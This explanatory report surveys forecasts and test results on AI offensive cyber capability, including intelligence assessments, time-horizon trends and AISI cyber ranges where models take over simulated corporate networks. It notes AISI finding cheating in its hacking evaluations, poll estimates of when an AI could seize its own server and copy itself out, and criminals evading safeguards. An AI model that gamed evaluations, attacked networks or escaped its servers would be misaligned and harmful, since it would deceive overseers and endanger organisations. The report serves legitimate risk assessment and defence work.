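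The agency expected only highly capable states to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It judged that most other groups would almost certainly focus on using or adapting commercial and open models. It considered skilled criminals highly likely to find ways around these models' safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service. It also expected organisations to create new openings for attackers by connecting AI systems to their own data and machinery, and warned that developers rushing to release a leading model might neglect security.

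The NCSC's boldest judgement was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". It said skilled attackers would need to stay involved, though it expected them to keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack. The agency did not define "advanced". An agent that defeated a well-defended network by itself would count, but one that broke into a badly protected business would not clearly do so. "To 2027" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year. In the same document, the agency warned that technical surprise was likely.

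### The forecasts to 2028, and what secret sources add

The agency's language became more urgent in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the alliance expected this within months rather than years. The same month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, judged that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

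In November 2026 the NCSC published its third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and an annual review, both covering the period to 2028. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency now thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends. It judged that China is the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure and is highly likely to intend to do so.

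This forecast will be easier to score than most of the earlier ones because a ransomware attack on infrastructure is a definite event. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", but they mostly concern trends with no threshold, such as attacks becoming more effective and efficient. An agency can be right about many such statements without showing much skill at prediction.

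The NCSC combines classified intelligence with academic, industry and public material. Tech Monitor reported that when the UK government released the 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden told a conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". Secret sources are most useful for judging what attackers are doing and intend to do, as in the judgement about China. They are probably much less useful for predicting how capable AI will be in two years, which depends on work inside private companies. Withers says that public reporting often lags behind what states do with new technology, but that the lag is probably smaller for AI because the private sector has driven recent progress.

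Readers cannot check the classified evidence or tell which judgements are based on it. Access to intelligence also does not guarantee that an assessment is up to date. On 3 November 2026, UK officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

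### The case that AI favours defenders

Forecasts of more frequent attacks do not predict how many will succeed. According to Martin, the NCSC judged in its 2026 review that "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or run the systems under attack. They can install sensors, change the layout and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work out all of this from the inside.

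Withers also argues that AI can respond as fast as an automated attack spreads, whereas intruders have often reached their goal before a human analyst has finished reading the first alerts. AI can also watch billions of events around the clock, which no security team could do. In Withers's view, defenders also benefit because they can pool what they learn, while attackers have to work in secret. Developers can strengthen this advantage by giving a powerful new model to the maintainers of critical software before anyone else can use it.

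Some of this is already happening. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026. The UK government trialled frontier AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. One fix to shared software protects every user who installs it, so defenders can share the work of finding flaws in a way that attackers usually cannot.

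### The case that AI favours attackers

The traditional argument for attackers is that they need only one way in. Withers describes three developments that could enlarge this advantage.

One factor is the cost of running the best models. Older security software cost almost nothing to run once written, so defenders could use it everywhere. The strongest AI models perform better the longer they run, and every hour costs money. Suppose a thorough AI search for vulnerabilities in one system costs $1,000. A company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could search ten for $10,000 and would need only one success. The price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a year later the company could repeat the search for $500,000 or less. But by then the attacker may be using a newer, more expensive model.

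This argument depends on stronger models continuing to find flaws that weaker ones miss. Withers expects them to, because complex software contains a practically unlimited number of flaws. If defenders could ever find nearly all the flaws that matter, attackers would gain little by spending more.

Sophisticated cyber attacks take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, so commanders cannot easily have the right target ready on the right day. Withers considers this one reason why Russian cyber attacks played only a modest part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Fully automated agents that needed only days would make such attacks practical in a military campaign, and could act too fast for diplomats to calm a crisis. They might also be harder to catch, since defenders often discover intruders by noticing messages to the people who control them.

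Unreliable AI is also a problem, more so for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose agent fails nine times in ten can keep trying, but a hospital can't use a security system that occasionally shuts down its network by mistake. Faster attacks push organisations to install fixes immediately, but a flawed update can also do great damage, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. An attacker may also be able to trick an automated defence into locking out its owner.

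Withers called a fully autonomous hacker "speculative" in September 2025 and thought AI still tended to help defenders at the margin. He discussed the case that AI favours attackers at greater length because a shift towards them would be so destabilising, and did not claim that the evidence for it was stronger. The technology has since advanced quickly, and in December 2026 the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

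### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly organisations can fix the flaws that AI finds. A large increase in discovered flaws helps an organisation that installs fixes within hours, but it can harm one that takes months, because each published fix also shows attackers where to look. The same AI model could therefore make a well-run bank safer and a hospital with old equipment less safe, which fits the divide that the NCSC forecast in 2025. In its 2026 review, the agency found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix.

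About fifty experts discussed the obstacles facing cyber defenders at a Washington meeting in July 2025, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They thought the technology held defenders back less than too many alerts, compliance rules, the cost of fitting new tools into old systems and the need to explain automated decisions. An earlier CSET study, described in CSET's *AI could help defend against cyberattacks*, found that machine learning helped to detect and sort attacks, but often by extending long-standing methods, and that it gave attackers new targets.

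The experts in Washington broadly agreed that attackers had adopted AI only gradually and that it had not yet changed the balance between attackers and defenders. They gave much the same explanation as CSET had in 2020, that criminals made plenty of money with stolen passwords and known software flaws and so had little reason to build anything new. This explains slow adoption only while AI tools are expensive or awkward to use, and cheap, ready-made agents would remove that barrier.

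Several participants expected defenders to fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, which would push attackers towards deceiving people with faked voices and messages. Two months earlier the NCSC had forecast nearly the opposite, that finding and exploiting flaws would be the most important use of AI. Both forecasts could be right if attackers turn to deception against organisations that fix flaws quickly and keep exploiting software at those that do not.

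AI's effect on attack and defence may also differ between the near and distant future. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which passes on NCSC advice in Northern Ireland, warns that AI is making attacks easier and faster in the near term but has strong potential for defence in the longer term. Buchanan and colleagues had expected the advantage to go to whoever had the most resources and expertise, whether attackers or defenders.

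Frontier developers ought to do well by that standard, since they have money, skilled staff and first use of the strongest models, but a state would also spend heavily to attack them. The participants in Washington thought that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up than to that of an organisation guarding sensitive national technology.

### Two polls on theft and security

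For AI 2027, Dean used two small polls in which respondents estimated the danger to model weights. Twenty-seven of the 30 people at an AI security workshop at FAR.Labs in Berkeley, California, answered the first on 16 November 2024.

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
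| No company will reach SL5 voluntarily, without strong legal pressure and US government help | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, one developer could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

The 78 per cent is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a theft. Someone who put the chance at 55 per cent would have agreed, as would someone who put it at 99 per cent. Respondents also had to decide for themselves which models count as frontier models. The SL5 statement is even harder to interpret, because it combines legal pressure with government help and sets no deadline.

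These figures could partly reflect chance. If the 27 had been a random sample of security professionals, the true share expecting a theft could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 89 per cent. The range for the SL5 statement would be 44 to 78 per cent, so even the majority would be in doubt. The sample was also not random. People who attend a workshop on AI security are more likely than other professionals to think that AI companies face serious attacks, and no statistical correction can show by how much. But they may also know more about the subject, so their view still has some value.

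The January 2025 poll, held during an online forecasting session that FAR.Labs also hosted, asked ten people for numbers instead of agreement. Dean reports these combined answers:

- The chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, despite efforts to prevent it, was 51 per cent. For a Chinese project it was 32 per cent.
- If a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the chance that the US government would find out within a month was 47 per cent.
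- If the government learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, the chance that it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months was 33 per cent.
- The chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028 was 42 per cent.

Respondents also thought that American AI would need a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as China's before sabotage could add a month to the US lead within three months. They thought an AI would need a horizon of about 271 days to take control of its own server in an SL4 data centre, and a slightly longer one to copy itself out.

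With so few respondents, one person changing an answer from 10 to 90 per cent would shift the average by eight points, so the decimal places in Dean's table are meaningless, as is the gap between 42 and 47 per cent. The larger differences are more informative. Multiplying 47 by 33 per cent gives only about a 15 per cent chance that the government would both discover a theft within a month and achieve SL5 within the following six. In the first poll, too, most respondents doubted that even $100 billion could buy SL5 so quickly.

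If each of the 200 researchers was equally and independently likely to be compromised, a 51 per cent chance of at least one spy implies a rate of about one in 280. Dean's own assumption for the leading American company in 2026 was one in 100. A lower rate is reasonable because the question described carefully chosen people, but the poll does not support Dean's higher figure.

Dean also adjusted some answers to suit the scenario, because AI advances faster and governments get more involved in AI 2027 than respondents may have assumed. He raised the 47 per cent slightly and had the government learn of the theft within a month. He also turned the 42 per cent for SL5 into a forecast that the leading company would reach SL5 around the end of 2027. This is a fair way to build a scenario, but it means the polls cannot independently support its dates.

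The larger group at the Washington meeting also worried about theft, which is some corroboration. But the organisers published no vote, and the meeting's partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Together, these sources show that concern about state theft was common among people who worked on the problem in 2024 and 2025, but they don't provide a reliable probability. If the respondents were right that the US government might well miss a theft for a month or more, the public might still not know in 2030 whether the majority in Berkeley had been correct.

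## Projections from measured trends

Polls and intelligence assessments depend on what people expect, while other forecasts extend trends in test results. Researchers usually measure each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. They then extend the trend across successive models. The hacking horizon in AI 2027 is a version of this measure that compares AI with a team of five, but most researchers use a single expert.

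### Measuring a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 computing tasks, from one-second choices to projects of up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of them, and a task's length was the average time of the successful attempts. They then ran each AI model on each task about eight times.

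Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the model's time horizon and *t* the length of a task, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

odds = (*h* / *t*)^β

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks, an 80 per cent chance, and 1 to 4 on eight-hour tasks, a 20 per cent chance.

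Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' horizons against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. If that continued, AI would manage tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the person. Its success rate varies widely between tasks of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

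### Doubling times for software and hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applied the method to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for hacking fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

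Independent researchers have reached similar figures. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) described a June 2025 analysis of five hacking benchmarks that found a doubling time of roughly five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research, which ran the 291-task study described in Import AI, also found fast growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the original software estimates with more tasks.

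| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | Not given | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Not given | 8 months |
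| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, from The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, from The Decoder | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Growth has almost certainly sped up since 2024, because METR and Lyptus both find faster growth in recent years than over the full periods they studied. The exact rate is less certain. When METR changed its tasks but kept mostly the same models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. AISI's estimate is more robust in one respect, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

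Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, clearly beat both of AISI's trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of hacking benchmarks. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" after two OpenAI models defeated its hardest simulated network. AISI had expected that test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). These results suggest that growth has stayed fast, but they do not provide a new doubling time.

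### When AI could run a campaign lasting months

A March 2026 paper on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents extended the two trends to estimate when AI could run a long hacking campaign without human help. Such an agent would have to be at least as capable as an OC3 operation, RAND's grade for a crime syndicate, and keep working for weeks or months against a well-defended network. Intruders typically steal data about three days after they first get in, but a whole campaign can last far longer. The SolarWinds espionage operation ran for roughly 9 to 15 months.

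The researchers set the threshold at a time horizon of one working month, counted as 192 hours. For the skills needed to run an operation, such as setting up servers, they used METR's software trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, and doubling every seven months would take it to 192 hours in late 2028. For hacking, they started from AISI's estimate of 80 minutes in mid-2025 and a doubling time of eight months, which would put the 192-hour horizon in the second quarter of 2030. If a campaign needed a six-month horizon, the dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

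This projection was meant as a rough illustration. The tests leave out several abilities that a real campaign needs, such as staying hidden for a long time, coordinating many copies of an agent and adapting to an opponent. An agent could run such a campaign on its own only when the last of these abilities to develop was good enough. Even then, attackers would need access to the model and enough money to run it.

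The one-month bar is a guess, and the true requirement could be well above or below 192 hours. An OC3 operation involves ten professionals for several months, and ten people working for three months put in about 5,000 hours. But a team can divide up much of that work, and METR does not count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task. Much of a long espionage campaign may also consist of waiting.

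### How the date moves with the doubling time

If the horizon starts at *S* hours, the target is *T* hours and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*T* / *S*)

A target of 192 hours is 144 times AISI's starting point of 80 minutes, or about 7.2 doublings. Reaching it would take 57 months if each doubling takes eight months, or 36 months if each takes five. The table counts from July 2025.

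| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 8 months each | Date at 5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 hours (one person for a month) | 7.2 | April 2030 | June 2028 |
| 1,152 hours (one person for six months) | 9.8 | January 2032 | July 2029 |
| 5,000 hours (ten people for three months) | 11.9 | June 2033 | June 2030 |

The faster rate brings the one-month target forward by almost two years and the 5,000-hour target by three. AISI's February estimate is close to five months, so the paper's 2030 date for hacking already looks too late by the paper's own method.

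Projections also depend on the starting horizon. Peters found a horizon of six minutes in June 2025, about a thirteenth of AISI's figure for roughly the same time, after giving the models one attempt at each task. That difference equals 3.7 doublings, or about 19 months at the faster rate. The choice of human experts matters less. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), which used results from a hacking competition, found that the horizon varied with which teams counted as experts but kept a similar order of magnitude.

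The starting point of a projection also depends on the testing budget. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because each one costs money. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to nearly nine months of progress at five months per doubling. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to keep to such a limit, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's simulated attacks did not plateau as computing budgets grew.

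### Weak points in the method

The tests contain very few tasks long enough to challenge current models. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. AISI had six such tasks, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Understanding AI noted that METR's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

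The choice of curve matters more when there are few hard tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, because the fitted curve became steeper. Excluding the tasks that METR had published cut the horizon to about 7 hours. Such errors make any single horizon estimate doubtful, but they affect a long projection less. An estimate that is double the true horizon shifts the projected date by only one doubling time, and Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than the individual points because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all models in the same direction.

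Most hacking tests also have no defender trying to stop the AI. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems. An attacker who has to avoid detection must work more slowly and can't always try again after a mistake. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" software tasks, such as those in changing environments, but improved on them at a similar rate. If defended networks follow the same pattern, the measured rate of improvement would still hold, but every projected date would be later.

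A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most real attacks. An operation of ten essential steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5.2's software horizon is 6 hours 34 minutes at 50 per cent reliability, but only 55 minutes at 80 per cent. The difference is almost three doublings, so an attacker who needed 80 per cent reliability would have to wait about 20 months longer at METR's original rate.

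Attackers who can tolerate frequent failures need a success rate much lower than 50 per cent. On the curve implied by GPT-5.2's two figures, the model would already have succeeded one time in ten on tasks of almost 150 hours. METR had no tasks over 30 hours to check this, so the estimate mainly shows how much the required success rate matters. Repeated attempts on one target also help less than the percentages imply, because a model fails some tasks every time.

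The trend could also slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Developers can raise a small share quickly but cannot keep doing so once the share is large. If the hacking horizon doubled every five months until mid-2027 and every eight months afterwards, it would reach 192 hours in early 2029. In AI 2027, growth speeds up instead, because AI accelerates its own development. Dean's figures for April to December 2027 imply a doubling about every 19 days, far faster than any measured trend.

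### Projections that have come due

In early 2025, Govind Pimpale and three colleagues predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from roughly 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by six large AI and technology companies, cited this projection to the US Congress in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole wrote that the leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026 and that Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Mythos.

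Meserole called the forecast "largely on point" and argued that the latest hacking abilities were not a sudden jump either. The first claim is fair, though the leading models had made only about three-quarters of the predicted gain before Mythos exceeded it. The second claim has less support, because Meserole listed a growing number of software flaws found by AI since 2024 but gave no forecast of that number. Both AISI and Epoch AI also found Mythos ahead of the trend for hacking. A percentage score also hides jumps near the top of its scale, since a model predicted to score 87 per cent can beat the prediction by at most 13 points.

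Forecasts of METR's software horizon have been too low. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about five hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range that only just includes the old trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast that allowed for some acceleration and put the horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached half that figure in February. It may never be possible to score the forecast exactly, because METR can't measure reliably above 16 hours with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that, as of 6 October 2026, METR had logged no update to its public measurements since 8 May.

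## Controlled tests of what AI can attack

To learn what kinds of target an AI model could break into, testers can give it a target, a goal and a budget, and count how often it succeeds. The target may be a short puzzle, a real program with a known flaw, or a cyber range that imitates a company's whole network. A time horizon gives little idea of how success varies between kinds of target, because it condenses hundreds of test runs into one number.

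As a trusted partner of the developers, AISI can switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour in public models. It does so to find out what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Customers get a more restricted version. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For weight theft, the results without safeguards matter more, because the safeguards would not restrict someone who stole the model.

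### Why puzzle scores stopped being useful

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" Cybench, the set of competition problems on which Dean based his forecast. The model scores close to the maximum, so Cybench can measure little further improvement. Dean had forecast a perfect score in December 2026 with ten attempts at each problem, but Mythos Preview came close in April with one attempt at each.

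Models are also solving more of AISI's own competition-style problems. Every leading model has fully solved the basic ones since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder. No model could solve any of the expert-level problems before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them in AISI's first test. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The slightly older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 per cent.

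A test can only rank models that still fail part of it. Some people overlooked this in spring 2026 when they argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributed the argument partly to comparisons on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. The highest achievable score can also be below 100 per cent, because some problems are faulty. Epoch AI judged about 5 per cent of the descriptions in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software flaws, too vague for a model to know which flaw to attack.

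A model may also score higher on old problems because it has read about them in training. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs programs from websites. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39 per cent, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. The newer flaws may be harder, so the gap does not measure how much the model had memorised. Still, the lower score is probably the better guide to how the model would do against a newly discovered flaw.

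Newer tests leave models more room to improve. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, built one from real systems and grouped the challenges by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges at the hardest level.

### A small network with weak defences

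Even a hard puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to carry out a sequence of steps across many machines. To test this, AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, testers told the model to attack, connected it to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at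 least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 later finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. That difference is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was worse, but the result did show that a second company had reached about the same level within weeks.

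In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to its partners. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. Chance could explain the improvement from three to six. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. No model had beaten that range before, and the earlier version had got stuck on its office computers before reaching the industrial part. The best model could then beat every AISI range at least some of the time.

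Other companies' scenarios were still difficult. On CyScenarioBench, a test by the company Irregular in which models must carry out complete operations, Mythos Preview finished 29.2 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, finished 36.7 per cent in June. The best model could therefore take over some simulated networks but not others.

### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI gave its next ranges stronger defences. It spent five months designing, building and securing the hardest of them, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences follow many recommended practices. The builders of earlier ranges had left a route for the model to find, but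 AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether a model could find one that nobody had left on purpose.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to take control of the research section and gave it no further guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The table compares this with the earlier results.

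| Simulated network | Defences | Model | Full successes | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, planted route | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Weak, planted route | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Weak, planted route | Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, planted route | Mythos Preview, partners' version | 3 of 10 | – |
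| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs show that the result is repeatable, and the true success rate on this network is very probably above 70 per cent. The runs do not show how often the model would succeed against a different network, because they all used the same one. AISI also counted only completed runs, so the figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out any that stopped early.

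The jump from no successes to all successes exaggerates how much the models' underlying skill changed. If an attack needs 20 steps in a row, raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 98 per cent raises the share of attacks completed from about 1 to 67 per cent. On Irregular's test, which scores each challenge separately, the gain was smaller, with GPT-6 Astra solving about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also reported that the models worked in ways it had not seen in its earlier ranges, forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools.

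GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Both cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer model's shorter runs cost less in total. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

An OC1 attacker, RAND's lowest grade, has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five median runs. So the price of computing no longer separates amateurs from professionals for this kind of work. But the $168 covers only use of the model. A real attacker would also have to get access to the network, hide where the attack came from, and obtain a model that does not refuse.

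### What the hardest test left out

AISI meant the models to start by breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, but a mistake in the setup of the range let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The runs therefore show what the models could do from a better starting position, but not that they could have got in from outside. The result is still meaningful because real networks also contain mistakes that an attacker would use.

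A more serious limit is that no security team watched Zero Energy's network, and neither people nor AI responded to signs of an intruder. The machines did have automated protection. In a median run, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra.

Some other differences are technical. AISI had to turn off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked software fixes released since September. The range was also small, with all its systems on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely heavily on cloud services. A large cloud provider may defend its systems better than Zero Energy's owner could. But the range also had no real employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old equipment that intruders often find useful.

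It is hard to tell whether these differences make the test easier or harder than a real attack overall. AISI pointed out that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is how they are more likely to be used at first.

A count of successes is reliable only if testers have checked how the model reached its goal, because a model that exploits a fault in the scoring gets credit for a skill it has not shown. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

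### A bigger jump in exploiting flaws than in finding them

An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both abilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found much better support for a leap in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

Most of the roughly fifteen tests in Epoch AI's combined index measure how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The two ranges overlap, but the models' scores were far apart on the newest tests, where both still had room to improve. Some people who had called the models equal had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as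 good as GPT-5.5.

No comparable test existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had made public. The number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. All 21 organisations were using Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to secure important software before attackers had equally capable models.

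Those figures don't prove a leap in ability, because Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An organisation that suddenly searches its code much harder will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that part of the increase came from effort rather than ability, but it doesn't show that the small models could have done the same work, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it somewhere in a large program.

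The strongest evidence against a leap in AI's ability to find flaws came from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool and one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could find in curl. This may not hold for ordinary software, which is checked less carefully and makes up most of what attackers face.

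Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview might be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. It thought the new model's practical advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This saves time for skilled people, who would otherwise have to check every report by hand.

### What the same ability did for defenders

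Glasswing's partners have published mostly favourable accounts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos Preview was as good as elite researchers but had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year of its usual security testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud business found more to improve in some of its most heavily tested code.

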